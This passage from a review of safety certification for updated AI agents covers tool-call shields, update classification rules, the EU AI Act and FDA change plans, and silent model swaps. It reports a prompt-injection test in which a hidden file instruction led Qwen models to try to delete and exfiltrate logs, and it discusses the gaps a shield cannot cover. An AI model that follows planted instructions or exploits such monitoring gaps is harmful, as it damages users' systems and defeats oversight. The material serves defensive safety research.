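In open-ended chat, by contrast, simply rerunning the same model changed the substance of 11% of Llama's replies and 21% of Qwen's. Updates without anchoring changed 40% to 51%. Anchored updates changed 23% to 25% on Qwen and 28% to 36% on Llama, so anchoring removed much of the added change, but no update could be certified as changing even as few as 10% of replies. A tiny random disturbance of the weights, with no training, changed 23% of replies on Qwen and 28% on Llama. Certifying chat would require software that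 gives identical results however it groups requests, or a test of how far an update's changes exceed the noise. Another language model judged whether replies had changed in substance, and the team did not check its verdicts against human judgments.

None of the experiments covers a prompt edit, a new tool or an agent that acts over several steps. A developer could count leakage after a prompt edit in the same way, because the test compares decisions regardless of how the update was made. But anchoring trains the weights, so it can't fix a prompt edit that leaks. For the refund tool, the shop could declare refund requests as the region and check whether the tool changes decisions on other requests. The certificate would then not cover the refunds themselves, because it doesn't apply inside the region.

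## Certificates tied to the tool interface instead of the model

The tests in the earlier sections measure what a particular agent does, so new weights or a new prompt can put every result in doubt. A developer can instead limit what any model can do through its tools, and certify that limit. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) place a filter between the model and its tools and calculate the highest probability of irreversible harm that any model could cause through it. The calculation assumes the worst possible model, so the developer doesn't have to repeat it when replacing the model.

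Engineers call such a filter a *shield*. It lists the permitted tool calls for each situation and blocks all others. Shields come from earlier research on control and reinforcement learning. Baheri and Wei's contribution is to compute the guarantee from ordinary logs of an agent at work, without knowing in advance how likely each outcome of a call is. They do not claim that independence from the model is new.

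### Reducing a transcript to a few facts

An agent's transcript has no fixed length, so engineers first replace it with a short list of yes-or-no facts. For the shop, these might be whether the agent has confirmed the customer's identity, whether it has opened an order, and whether it has changed an address. Three facts give at most 2³ = 8 situations, or *states*. The engineers also sort tool calls into a fixed list of types, including HALT, which hands the case to a human and ends the episode.

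They then mark the states in which irreversible harm has happened, and list the possible next states for each combination of state and call (a *row*). The certificate rests on four assumptions:

- *The facts are sufficient.* Given the state and the call, nothing else in the transcript affects the probabilities of the next state.
- *Harm is permanent.* An agent that has entered a harmful state stays there, so a later repair does not cancel the harm.
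- *Stopping is safe.* HALT is always available, and no harm follows it.
- *The environment treats every model alike.* The same call in the same state has the same outcome probabilities whichever model makes it.

The engineers must also list every outcome that can occur, because omitting one invalidates the bound. Including an outcome that cannot occur only loosens it.

### Calculating the worst case

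Software estimates the outcome probabilities of each row from the logs, and allows for sampling error with a radius:

β = √((2 / *n*) × ln((2^*k* − 2) × *R* / δ))

Here *n* is the number of observations used for the row, *k* the number of possible outcomes (at least two), *R* the number of rows, and δ the allowed probability of an error in any of them. With 1,000 observations, two outcomes, 20 rows and a 5% error allowance,

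β = √(0.002 × ln 800) ≈ 0.12

The radius limits the total change in probability across all outcomes. Raising one outcome's probability by 0.058 lowers the combined probability of the others by the same amount, for a total change of 0.116, which is the unrounded radius. An outcome that never occurred in the 1,000 observations could therefore still have a probability of up to 5.8%.

The agent that produced the logs chose its own calls, so the number of observations in a row may depend on earlier outcomes. To avoid the bias this could cause, the developer fixes *n* for each row before looking at the logs, and the software uses only the first *n* observations. If a row has fewer than *n*, the software treats that row's probabilities as completely unknown.

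Let V_*k*(*s*) be the worst probability of harm within *k* more calls, starting from state *s*. It is 1 in a harmful state and 0 after HALT. In any other state it is 0 when no calls remain, and otherwise

V_*k*(*s*) = max over *a*, max over *q* of Σ *q*(*s*′) × V_(*k*−1)(*s*′)

where *a* ranges over the permitted calls, *q* over the outcome probabilities that the logs do not rule out, and the sum over the possible next states *s*′. The software works backwards from the last call. At each step it takes the most dangerous permitted call together with the least favourable probabilities. If the assumptions hold, then with 95% confidence no model behind the shield exceeds the resulting bound, even one that is trying to do harm.

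Suppose a fault in the shop's order system could apply an address change to the wrong customer's record, although this never happened in 1,000 logged changes. The worst model would repeat the call as often as it could. If an episode allows ten calls and the bound on the probability of harm is 0.058 per call, the bound for the episode is 1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁰, or about 45%. The shop would need roughly 128,000 observations of that call to reduce the episode bound to 5%.

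Some of this looseness comes from the formula, which gives the same radius whether the logs show no faults or hundreds. An exact bound like the one in the first section, with the same error allowance for the row, would limit the fault rate to about 0.6% per call. The shop could also change the shield to permit only one address change per episode. The worst model would then get one chance instead of ten, and even the looser formula would give a bound of about 6%.

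A shield that permits only HALT always has a certified risk of zero, but it also prevents the agent from doing anything. Baheri and Wei therefore start by permitting every call, then remove one call in one state at a time until the risk bound meets the developer's limit. They prefer to remove calls that add a lot of risk and that an agent pursuing the task would seldom need. This procedure is not guaranteed to find the least restrictive shield. The developer can use the same logs to choose the shield and to certify it, because the error allowance covers all rows at once, whichever calls the shield permits.

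### Tests on a grid and in a file system

To check the bound against a known answer, Baheri and Wei used a 7 × 7 grid on which an agent must cross from one corner to the opposite corner without entering the nine central squares. Moves go wrong 16% of the time. Without a shield, the worst controller reaches the forbidden squares almost every time. A shield built from 12,000 logged episodes had a certified risk of 7.2%, about eight times its exact worst-case risk of 0.9%. The true risk stayed below the certified risk in all 200 repetitions with new logs, 100 at each of two log sizes.

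The other test environment was a simulated file system. The agent's task was to change a file in the live system after getting confirmation. It could do harm by giving itself write access before confirmation and then altering files, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never took either route.

A simpler method treated the logged frequencies as exact, so it gave these unseen routes a probability of zero. It certified zero risk and blocked nothing, and an adversarial controller then caused harm in all 200 repetitions. The robust method blocked about four of the 96 combinations of state and call, and the adversary caused no harm. Blocking every combination with fewer than ten observations was also safe, but it removed 77 of the 96.

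Although the hazard did not appear in the logs, the engineers had marked which states were harmful and listed which calls could lead to them. The result shows that the method can guard against a known hazard that has never occurred, but it would miss a hazard that nobody had listed.

Next, the team put seven controllers behind a single shield built from the scripted agent's logs. One was the scripted agent itself, and the others were Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, each at temperatures 0 and 1. Each controller ran 150 episodes, 39 of which included a file with a hidden instruction to delete the live system's logs and mail them out. The table lists five of the seven controllers.

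| Controller | Unsafe, no shield → shield | Task completed, no shield → shield |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% → 0% | 99.3% → 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% → 0% | 3.3% → 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% → 0% | 55.3% → 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% → 0% | 59.3% → 59.3% |

None of the seven controllers produced an unsafe outcome in its 150 episodes (1,050 in total). At 95% confidence, this count alone limits each controller's unsafe rate to about 2% and their average to 0.29%. Without the shield, the 7-billion-parameter model at temperature 0 followed the hidden instruction to a harmful end in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. With the shield, it still tried to delete the logs in all 39, and the shield blocked each attempt. The attack therefore still worked on the model, and only the tool interface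 prevented the harm.

These are small models from 2024 in an environment Baheri and Wei designed. The guarantee does not depend on a model's ability, but a more capable model may be better at finding a route the engineers did not foresee.

### Which updates leave the certificate standing

This certificate still holds after a fine-tune that weakens refusals, an edit to the system prompt or a complete change of model, because its bound already includes the worst choices any of these changes could produce. This is true provided that the environment, tool interface, permissions, facts and definition of harm stay the same. The agent can also rewrite its notes or workflow, as long as it cannot alter or bypass the shield.

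The certificate holds even after changes the developer does not know about. Balachandran lists silent model swaps by outside providers among the updates that may make a system worse. A behavioural test can detect such a swap only after the new model has begun to answer, whereas the shield restricts the new model from its first call.

A new tool is different. If the shop adds its refund tool, every state in which the agent could call it adds a row without data. The shop then has three options:

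- *Block it.* The old bound still holds, provided the tool's installation has not changed how the other systems respond.
- *Test it.* The shop runs the tool in a copy of the payment system until each new row has enough observations, then repeats the calculation. The copy must behave like the real system. Going from 20 to 28 rows widens the radius of the old rows by only about 2.5%.
- *Assume the worst.* The software gives the worst listed outcome a probability of 100%. For refunds, that outcome is a payment to the wrong person, so the shield ends up blocking the tool anyway. A tool that looks up opening hours may have no harmful outcome on its list, in which case the shield can permit it immediately.

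Baheri and Wei did not test an added tool, so these options follow from how their method handles calls with too little data. The refund tool also changes the permissions and the definition of harm. The shop may need to add a fact to the state, such as whether the agent has already refunded the order. This splits each old state in two, and some of the old rows may then have too few observations.

Replacing the model affects behavioural tests more than adding a tool does, which is the reverse of the order for these certificates. Balachandran's audit takes more work the more the updated agent disagrees with the old one. A new model can disagree on any request, whereas adding a refund tool that the agent rarely calls may leave most results on the old requests unchanged.

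| Update | Old behavioural results | Interface certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Model swap | All in doubt, often with many disagreements | Stands |
| Fine-tune | All in doubt, with few or many disagreements | Stands |
| Prompt edit | All in doubt, with few or many disagreements | Stands |
| Rarely used new tool | Many may still hold | New rows without data |

The reversal applies to the evidence the shop already has. Neither kind of certificate contains evidence about the refunds themselves. The order in the behavioural column is only a tendency. A single added sentence can change behaviour more than a fine-tune, and just showing a model new tools can weaken its refusals.

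### Missing facts and harms outside the tool calls

The recorded facts may leave out something that affects the outcome. Whether an address change reaches the right customer depends mostly on the customer number the model enters. If the engineers record only that the agent called "change address", a fine-tune that makes the model careless with that number will change the probabilities of the call's outcomes. The certificate assumes these probabilities are the same for every model, so it becomes invalid even though its stated bound has not changed. To prevent this, the shop's software could compare the number with the confirmed customer's and treat a mismatch as a separate type of call, which the shield blocks.

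Baheri and Wei look for missing facts by testing whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one. In the file system, none of the 15 rows with enough data showed this dependence. When the team deleted the fact that recorded confirmation, four of seven rows showed it. The test can therefore show that a set of facts is insufficient, but it cannot prove that a set is sufficient, because it checks only one kind of dependence and only the rows the agent visited.

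Even a weak dependence on history can substantially raise the bound on harm. If history can shift the outcome probabilities of a row by a total of η, the bound rises by up to *T* × η / 2, where *T* is the number of calls in an episode. The largest shift measured in the file system was 0.08, which would add 40 percentage points over ten calls. That shift may be pure noise, since randomly shuffled data produced values up to about 0.20. But η would have to be at most 0.01 to limit the increase to five points over ten calls, and these logs are too small to confirm that.

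An agent may also cause harm without making a listed call. The shield checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from revealing one customer's address to another in a reply, or from flattering a user into a bad decision. The shop's original certificate counted disclosing an address as a failure, but an interface certificate can cover this failure only if sending a reply is a listed call and software can recognise a reply that discloses an address. Most of the harmful answers in the fine-tuning experiments were text, so a shop with a shield still has to test its model's replies after a weight update.

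A third objection is that a strict shield makes the agent less useful. On the grid, the shield blocked 50.5% of the combinations of state and move. It would have blocked 25.5% if the software could use every logged observation instead of a preset number of them. In the file system, the scripted agent and the 7-billion-parameter models completed as many tasks with the shield as without it, and the 3-billion-parameter model at temperature 0 completed far more. That model had been changing permissions before asking for confirmation, and when the shield blocked the call, it asked.

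The improvement depended on letting the model try again after a blocked call, and the software ended an episode only at the fourth blocked call in a row. The smallest model at temperature 0 began every episode with the forbidden permission change and never completed a task. A shield doesn't make a model competent, so the shop has to test separately whether a new model still does its work.

### Six kinds of change to an AI analyst

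In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) apply a similar idea to agents that analyse data. Such an agent might read a drug study and decide whether a generic product delivers the same amount of the active substance to the body as the original. They set a 5% limit on the *Type I error rate*, which is how often the agent claims a finding when the finding is false.

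A model swap can raise this rate far above its target. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a data-analysis agent with a target error rate of 10%. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised the agent's estimated error rate from 8.2% to 78.0%.

To fix this, they confine the agent to a set of *allowed paths*. Each path is a complete sequence of steps that ends in a decision computed by fixed code, and the language model only chooses which path to follow. The team then tests a rule that reports a finding whenever *any* allowed path would report one. No model can report more false findings than this rule, whichever paths it chooses. Checking each analysis separately would not be enough, because combining analyses can raise the error rate. In one example, two tests each had an error rate near 5%, but using the second whenever the first found nothing raised the rate to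 5.87%.

The paper sorts changes into six kinds according to the evidence each requires before deployment:

| What the change does | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot affect any decision | New report formatting | Proof that the code behind every decision is identical |
| Keeps the allowed paths and their decision code | Model swap, prompt edit, new temperature | None beyond the earlier test of the any-path rule |
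| Can only turn a claim into a referral to a human | Stricter rule for asking for review | None |
| Claims a finding only where a fixed reference analysis does | Extra check that can only veto a claim | Proof from the design, plus a valid reference analysis |
| Chooses among validated analyses without using their results | Analysis chosen by the study design declared in advance | Validation of every analysis in the group |
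| Anything else | New exclusion rule, new input | New simulations, with new scenarios for new inputs |

A fine-tune belongs with model swaps if it doesn't change the paths or their code. Letting the agent refer more cases to a human corresponds to a stricter shield, because in both methods removing an option can never raise the bound. A tool that gives the agent a new kind of data falls under "anything else". So does a change that only tests suggest leaves every decision the same, because a test is weaker evidence than a proof.

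Changes that need new simulations go through *continual validation*. The software freezes the new version and simulates studies in which any claim would be false, under many combinations of sample size, dropout and other conditions. It deploys the version only if the upper confidence bound on its error rate is at most 4.52% under every combination. All attempts share one error budget, which limits the probability of *ever* approving a version above that level to 0.5%. Together, the two limits cap the error rate of each decision at 5%.

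In the drug-study example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. When the team deployed every working update without a check, all 20 runs at some point used a version with an error rate above 5%, and the highest error rate was 9.8%. With continual validation, no deployed version had an error rate above 4.52%, and the final agent had 82% of the *power* it reached when the team selected updates by their true error rates. Power here is the chance of recognising equivalent products.

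Each validation used about 447 million simulated studies but typically took only 18 minutes on one graphics processor, because it ran the fixed decision code without the language model. Running the full agent on the 500,000 studies for just one set of conditions would have cost about $750,000. The team compared the full agent with the code in 14 cases, and the decisions matched every time.

The guarantee covers only the conditions that the simulations include. To show this, Sun and colleagues wrote four updates that behaved normally at the sample sizes in the simulations and relaxed the analysis at other sizes. With a fixed set of conditions, the procedure approved all four in each of three runs, although error rates at the other sizes reached 9.8%. When it also drew conditions at random after freezing each version, it rejected all four every time.

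For the six kinds of change, the table covers only evidence about false statistical findings. An agent can meet the 5% limit and still cause harm by disclosing patient records or writing a misleading report. "None" therefore means that a change needs no further evidence about false findings. A model swap that qualifies may still need new safety tests.

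## Rules that decide what to retest by the kind of change

Before testing an update, a developer can use the six kinds of change in Sun and colleagues' paper to decide what evidence it needs, but these cover only false statistical findings. Other rules of this type apply to safety evidence in general or to the legal approval of a product. The developer classifies the change, and its class determines which tests she must repeat.

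### The Evidence Validity Register

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether a company may operate an AI system. The method's *Evidence Validity Register* has an entry for each piece of evidence behind a safety claim. The entry *pins* the evidence to the configuration that produced it: the model, prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory, workflow, data, and control and monitoring settings. It also lists an owner, a review date, *triggers* (events that put the evidence in doubt), and sometimes an expiry date.

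The company rates how strongly the evidence depends on each component. When a component changes, somebody rates the size of the change, and a default table combines the two ratings.

| Evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevantly | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripherally | No effect | No effect | Review |

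- *No effect* means that the company only records the change.
- *Review* means that a person confirms that the evidence still holds.
- *Retest* means that the company cannot use the evidence for new decisions until it has rerun the test. An existing authorisation can rest on it until a stated deadline.
- *Invalid* means that the evidence no longer supports the claim.

The table does not include the kind of component, so a major change to the model and a major change to the prompt have the same effect on evidence that depends equally on both. Any difference between the effects of a fine-tune and a prompt edit must come from the dependency ratings, which the company sets itself.

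A claim whose evidence becomes invalid reverts to "unresolved". If the claim concerns a severe or irreversible harm, the company may then operate the system only under restrictions that block that harm.

Srivastava describes an invented customer-service agent that can pay refunds. A server outside the model is supposed to reject refunds above a limit, and the company decided beforehand to accept a failure rate of at most 10%. In a first test, the server blocks all 25 forced attempts, but the upper bound on its failure rate is 13.7%, so the claim is unresolved. After the company adds an independent check, all 60 attempts in a second test are blocked. The upper bound falls to 6.0%, so the claim counts as supported.

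The model and the server check are critical to this evidence, and the prompt is relevant to it. A major model change therefore invalidates the evidence, a minor model change requires a retest, and a small prompt edit has no effect. Evidence about how quickly staff detect a problem does not depend on the model, so it still holds after either model change.

One of these ratings is doubtful. The claim is that the server blocks excessive refunds *whatever the model does*, and the testers forced the attempts instead of waiting for the model to make them. By Baheri and Wei's reasoning, such a result should still hold with a new model. Srivastava also chose the ratings to reproduce a table of impacts in an earlier specification, so the example cannot show that the ratings are right.

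### The shop's three updates in the register

Suppose the shop enters its certificate from 300 clean episodes and rates the model, prompt and tools as critical.

For the fine-tune on polite transcripts, the result is "retest" if the shop calls the change minor and "invalid" if it calls it major. *R-BED* does not define the three sizes of change. In practice, the shop has to run the 300 requests again either way. The label determines whether the updated agent can stay in service on the old evidence in the meantime. In both cases, the person responsible for the authorisation must review it and make the decision herself.

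The extra line about returns looks like a patch. Because the certificate depends critically on the prompt, a person has to review it, but nobody has to run a test. If the shop had rated the prompt as only relevant, as in Srivastava's example, nobody would have to review it either.

The refund tool is the hardest change to classify. The register counts only declared dependencies and matches a change to an entry by the component's kind and identity. If the shop listed its tools one by one, the new tool matches no entry, so the certificate would appear to remain valid. If it listed the whole set of tools as one component, the addition leads to a retest or invalidates the certificate, but rerunning the 300 old requests would still produce no refunds.

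Two other rules partly fill this gap. Evidence awaiting a retest cannot justify giving the agent more authority, and Srivastava treats every intervention as a new claim that needs its own evidence. The shop would therefore have to write a claim about refunds and test it. This is an interpretation of the rules, since none of Srivastava's four worked examples adds a tool.

The register is still useful because, unlike a single certificate, it can record what each piece of evidence depends on. The shop could enter both its behavioural results and a shield's certificate, listing the model as a dependency of the results but not of the certificate. A fine-tune would then put only the behavioural results in doubt.

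Small changes can also add up. Ten one-line edits each lead to a review but no retest, even if together they rewrite most of the prompt. Srivastava does not solve this problem but advises companies to set their own limit on cumulative change.

### The evidence for the default table

No experiment supports the table. Srivastava calls its values illustrative and describes the register as a proposal without empirical validation. The paper lists seven hypotheses to test later, including whether reviewers agree on the status of a claim and whether keeping the records is an acceptable burden for teams. None of them covers whether a change that the table rates "no effect" leaves the test results unchanged.

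Experiments on other systems suggest that the table would make errors in both directions. In Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios, a single added sentence turned GPT-5.5's choices unsafe, though by length it would count as a patch. Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with only ten examples. Putting GPT-5.2 inside the STELLA scaffold was a major change, yet it did not increase failed requests, while the DrugAgent scaffold, a change of the same kind, led to many more.

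A company could avoid the first kind of error by rating any edit to a critical component as at least minor. That would make the register safer, but it would require a retest after almost every update, which the register is meant to avoid.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. A *substantial modification* makes it legally a new system that needs a new assessment. As Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains, a later change is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and if it does one of two things:

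- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or
- it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

The first condition is hard to apply before testing, because a developer may not know whether an update affects accuracy or robustness until she measures them. The Act's preamble, as quoted on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, is broader and covers any change that *may* affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A developer can judge this in advance, but almost any change to a language model may affect its accuracy.

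The definition doesn't mention prompts or tools. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that may alter a system's risk, including fine-tuning on different data, added tools, agent scaffolds, and system prompts revised in ways that unlock new capabilities. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. For now, a prompt edit or a new tool counts if it has one of the two effects above, and the text doesn't explain further how to decide whether it does.

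Schnurr's example of a retailer's hiring system shows that some changes are hard to classify. If the retailer starts using the system to choose employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. It is less clear whether retraining the model on the latest year of applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off through a settings page, would also be substantial. Lowering the cut-off changes no code or training data, but it can change who gets an interview.

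Changes planned in advance are exempt, and the Act states this separately for systems that continue to learn in use. A change to such a system is not substantial if the provider determined it beforehand in the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. The change must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that first assessment. Usama and Qadir's test of declared changes measures how much an update altered outside the declared region, but the Act sets no numerical limit on such changes.

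An exempt update can still affect other systems. In a second example, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' surgical risk, and other systems use the score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. The scoring system's provider recalibrates its model under a plan declared in advance. The scores become more accurate for elderly patients, but the other systems now receive inputs unlike those their makers validated them on. The risk to patients may have changed, even though no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

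The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date have a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly after that date. All the duties then apply, including the conformity assessment. The regulation's explanation of this rule does not say whether a prompt is part of a system's design.

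The shop's agent would probably fall outside these rules. The Annex III areas listed in Mondaq's *EU AI Act* include employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, but not ordinary customer service. But if the shop's managers began using the agent to filter job applications, its purpose would become high-risk. The shop could then take on the duties of a provider even if it hadn't changed the prompt. Since the agent never had a conformity assessment, there would be no assessed version to compare it with.

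### A compute threshold and plans approved in advance

The Commission uses a numerical rule for the separate question of when a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model. Its July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold: the modification must use one third of the computing power used to train the original. A prompt edit or a new tool involves no training, so neither can reach the threshold, however much it changes behaviour. The ten-example fine-tune that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals would also fall far below it. The threshold is predictable because it depends on computing power, but computing power is a poor measure of how a change affects safety.

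The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device submit a *predetermined change control plan* for approval together with the device. Under its guidance of December 2024, the plan has three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
2. The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, including the results it must achieve.
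3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the protocol, but it must still test them. The plan therefore separates who must approve a change from what evidence the change requires, two decisions that the Evidence Validity Register combines.

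By this logic, a prompt edit could qualify if the maker had described it precisely and set a test for it, but "improve the prompt as needed" would be too vague. Adding a tool that gives the device a new use would normally fall outside the plan, because planned changes must keep the device within its intended use.

The table compares how each rule treats two of the shop's updates, assuming that the rule applied to the shop at all.

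| Rule | Prompt edit | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava's default table | At most a review, if rated a patch | Depends on how the entry lists tools |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not named; counts if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Not named; same test |
| Commission's compute threshold | Never counts | Never counts |
| FDA change plan | New approval unnecessary if the plan covers it | Same, but only within the intended use |

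### When a rule by kind of change is useful

Classifying a change under these rules takes a few minutes, whereas Bhardwaj estimates that a full set of test runs can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The rules are also predictable, so a developer can budget for a retest before building the candidate, and a supplier and its customer can write the triggers into a contract. Statistical comparison has neither advantage, because it needs a working candidate and its outcome is unknown until the end.

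The objection is that the developer must judge a change by how it looks, and small edits can have large effects. Suppose the shop makes 50 small prompt edits a year and tests none of them. If only 2% of them do serious damage, the shop will release an average of one harmful edit a year, with about a 64% chance of releasing at least one.

An unnecessary retest costs the shop money, while a mistaken waiver exposes its customers to failures that nobody has measured. The rules are therefore better suited to deciding how much to test than whether to test at all. The rating "invalid" is useful even without experiments to support it, because a mistake leads only to an unnecessary retest. But "no effect" is a prediction about behaviour, and the evidence so far gives little reason to trust it for changes to prompts or weights. A "no effect" rating is easier to defend when the test never involved the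 changed component, as with the detection drill in Srivastava's example.

A short spot check after every edit would catch some of the mistakes if it included the right cases, such as the harmful histories in Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios.

### Updates that the provider does not announce

All of these rules depend on somebody knowing about the change. Many companies rent their model from a provider, which can alter the weights, the safety policies or the servers without changing the model's name. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that because of such updates, a company can't assume it can freeze a configuration once it has been certified. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) says that in regulated software, a large enough shift in behaviour may require a new assessment or even a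 notice to the regulator.

An unannounced change produces no entry in the Evidence Validity Register, so only monitoring or the scheduled expiry of an authorisation can expose it. Srivastava's illustrative schedule for the riskiest systems ends every authorisation after at most 90 days. If a provider replaced the model on a random day of a 90-day authorisation and monitoring missed it, the shop would run an untested configuration for 45 days on average before the authorisation expired.

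*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that the company using the model should do its own checking. The company writes *production contracts*, which are measurable rules for the model's behaviour. It then groups its test prompts by risk, so that an improvement in one group cannot hide a loss in another, and runs each prompt several times. A *compatibility gate* compares each group's results with the contract and triggers a review if any group falls short. For a programming assistant, for example, the gate might require that more than 95% of database code passes its tests, that all structured output is valid, and that no code has a security flaw.

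The team tried this by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. Database and authentication code stayed stable from one model to another, but structured output often broke. One model wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. Because these differences were between models with different names, they show that the tests can find regressions but provide little evidence about hidden updates.

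Only one observation concerns a hidden update. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues take this as a sign of a silent change to the provider's systems, but chance could also explain it. A model that fails on 10% of runs has about a 24% probability of passing five runs on one day and failing at least one of five on the next, and this could have happened on any of the team's 25 prompts. The incidents the paper cites are stronger evidence of silent changes. In 2025, Anthropic reported faults in its own systems that had degraded Claude Sonnet 4 with no change to the interface, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

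The thresholds need the same statistical care as any certificate. If all 25 outputs in a group are valid, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. If a hidden update raised the failure rate from zero to 10%, a daily run of 25 prompts would have a 93% chance of showing at least one failure on the first day. If the rate rose only to 1%, the chance would be 22%.

A gate can hold back an update only if the company decides when to adopt it. After an unannounced change, the new model is already answering customers, so the gate can only raise an alarm so that the company can switch to a fallback. If the old model is no longer available, the company also can't use DISCERN's method of running both versions on the same traffic. It would have to compare the new answers with recorded ones, so it needs to save repeated runs of its test prompts while it still trusts the model.

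## How far results carry across update types, model families and domains

Rules that sort changes by kind, such as Srivastava's register, assume that a given kind of change has much the same effect on every model and task. An experiment can support that assumption only for the updates, models and tasks it includes. The table compares eight studies and proposals on this point.

| Work | What changes | Models | Domains | Failure measured | Kinds of update compared on the same model and test? |
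|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Qadir | Weights, by several training methods and knowledge editors | Qwen2.5 (1.5B–72B), Llama 8B, Mistral 7B | Eleven, including medicine, law and news | Decisions changed outside the declared region | Yes, but only changes to weights |
| Balachandran | Retraining, compression, LoRA | Small classifiers, Pythia (160M–1.4B) | Text, documents, images | Wrong classifications | Yes, but only changes to weights |
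| *Safe Personal RSI* | System prompt | Qwen and GPT models | Personal assistance | Breaches of the owner's authority and privacy | Only prompt edits |
| Lee and colleagues | Five scaffolds | Four GPT models | Chemistry | Harmful help | Only scaffolds |
| Gringras | Three scaffolds | Six models from six companies | Bias, misconceptions, sycophancy, refusals | Unsafe answers | Only scaffolds |
| Shao and colleagues | Weights, memory, tools, workflow | Mostly different for each kind | Coding, computer use, customer service and others | Harmful code, unsafe answers and actions | No |
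| Baheri and Wei | The model behind a shield | A script and three sizes of Qwen2.5 | Simulated file system | Irreversible harm | Only model swaps |
| Srivastava | Any component, by rule | None | Invented examples | None | No experiment |

None of the eight papers compares fine-tuning, a prompt edit and a new tool on the same model with the same test. Shao and colleagues covered the most kinds of update, but even their memory and workflow experiments, which shared a test, used different models.

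### Which conclusions rest on matched comparisons

Two updates are *matched* if they start from the same model and the tester uses the same test and scoring for both. The claim that the training method affects leakage is well supported by this standard, because Usama and Qadir trained the same medical and policy updates in several ways on the same models and traffic. The finding that scaffolds differ greatly in their effect on one model also comes from matched updates. Takehi and colleagues compared matched updates too, varying prompts and tools separately on five models, and found that the tools mattered more.

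There is no such support for the claim that fine-tuning is more dangerous than a prompt edit, or for the claim that it is less dangerous. Rodríguez Salgado's added sentence had a much larger effect on GPT-5.5 than harmless training data had on GPT-3.5 Turbo in Qi and colleagues' experiments. But GPT-5.5 is a much newer model, the tests were different, and the sentence pushed the model towards repeating harmful steps, while the training data was unrelated to harm.

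Some conclusions need no comparison across models because they follow from how a method works. Baheri and Wei's bound covers every model family as long as its assumptions hold. 300 old episodes without a refund contain no evidence about refunds, whatever model the shop uses.

Patterns in leakage may also carry over between models better than the amount of leakage. Llama usually leaked more than Qwen, but within each of six models, the variants that had moved further from the incumbent on out-of-scope questions leaked more (rank correlation 0.96 to 1.00). The correlation was somewhat weaker within single training methods (0.71 to 0.96). A developer with a new model could therefore expect variants that diverge more to leak more, but she would have to measure how much they leak. All of this evidence concerns weight updates and multiple-choice decisions.

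### Experiments that vary two things at once

In a *crossed* design, researchers test every version of one factor with every version of another. This lets them detect an *interaction*, where the effect of one factor depends on the other.

Gupta and Tanwisuth crossed eight types of system prompt with three levels of clarity and wrote three variants of each combination, for a total of 72 prompts. Models with full coverage answered the same 3,370 test items under each prompt, giving about 243,000 answers per model. Because the 13 models came from eight families, the study gives good evidence of how far a prompt's effect carries from one family to another, but it didn't test updates to weights or tools.

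*SameFact* (2026) changed one safety-relevant fact about a task and measured how much six models changed their response. The experiment crossed two factors: whether the model met the decision as a separate checkpoint or in the natural course of its work, and whether it had two options or an open choice. The checkpoint made every model more sensitive to the fact, by 8.4 to 29.3 percentage points. The effect of the number of options varied by model, as did the interaction between the two factors. A study of one model could not have distinguished the effect shared by all six from those that varied.

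*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B on the same 250 prompts in three settings, one of them without tools, for a total of 1,500 evaluations. The prompts were ordinary operational requests, some with false claims of authority or emergencies, so the study tests for failures that occur without an attacker. It covers two model families and no changes to the weights.

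There seems to be no published experiment that crosses fine-tuning, prompt edits and added tools over several model families and domains.

### What a full design would need

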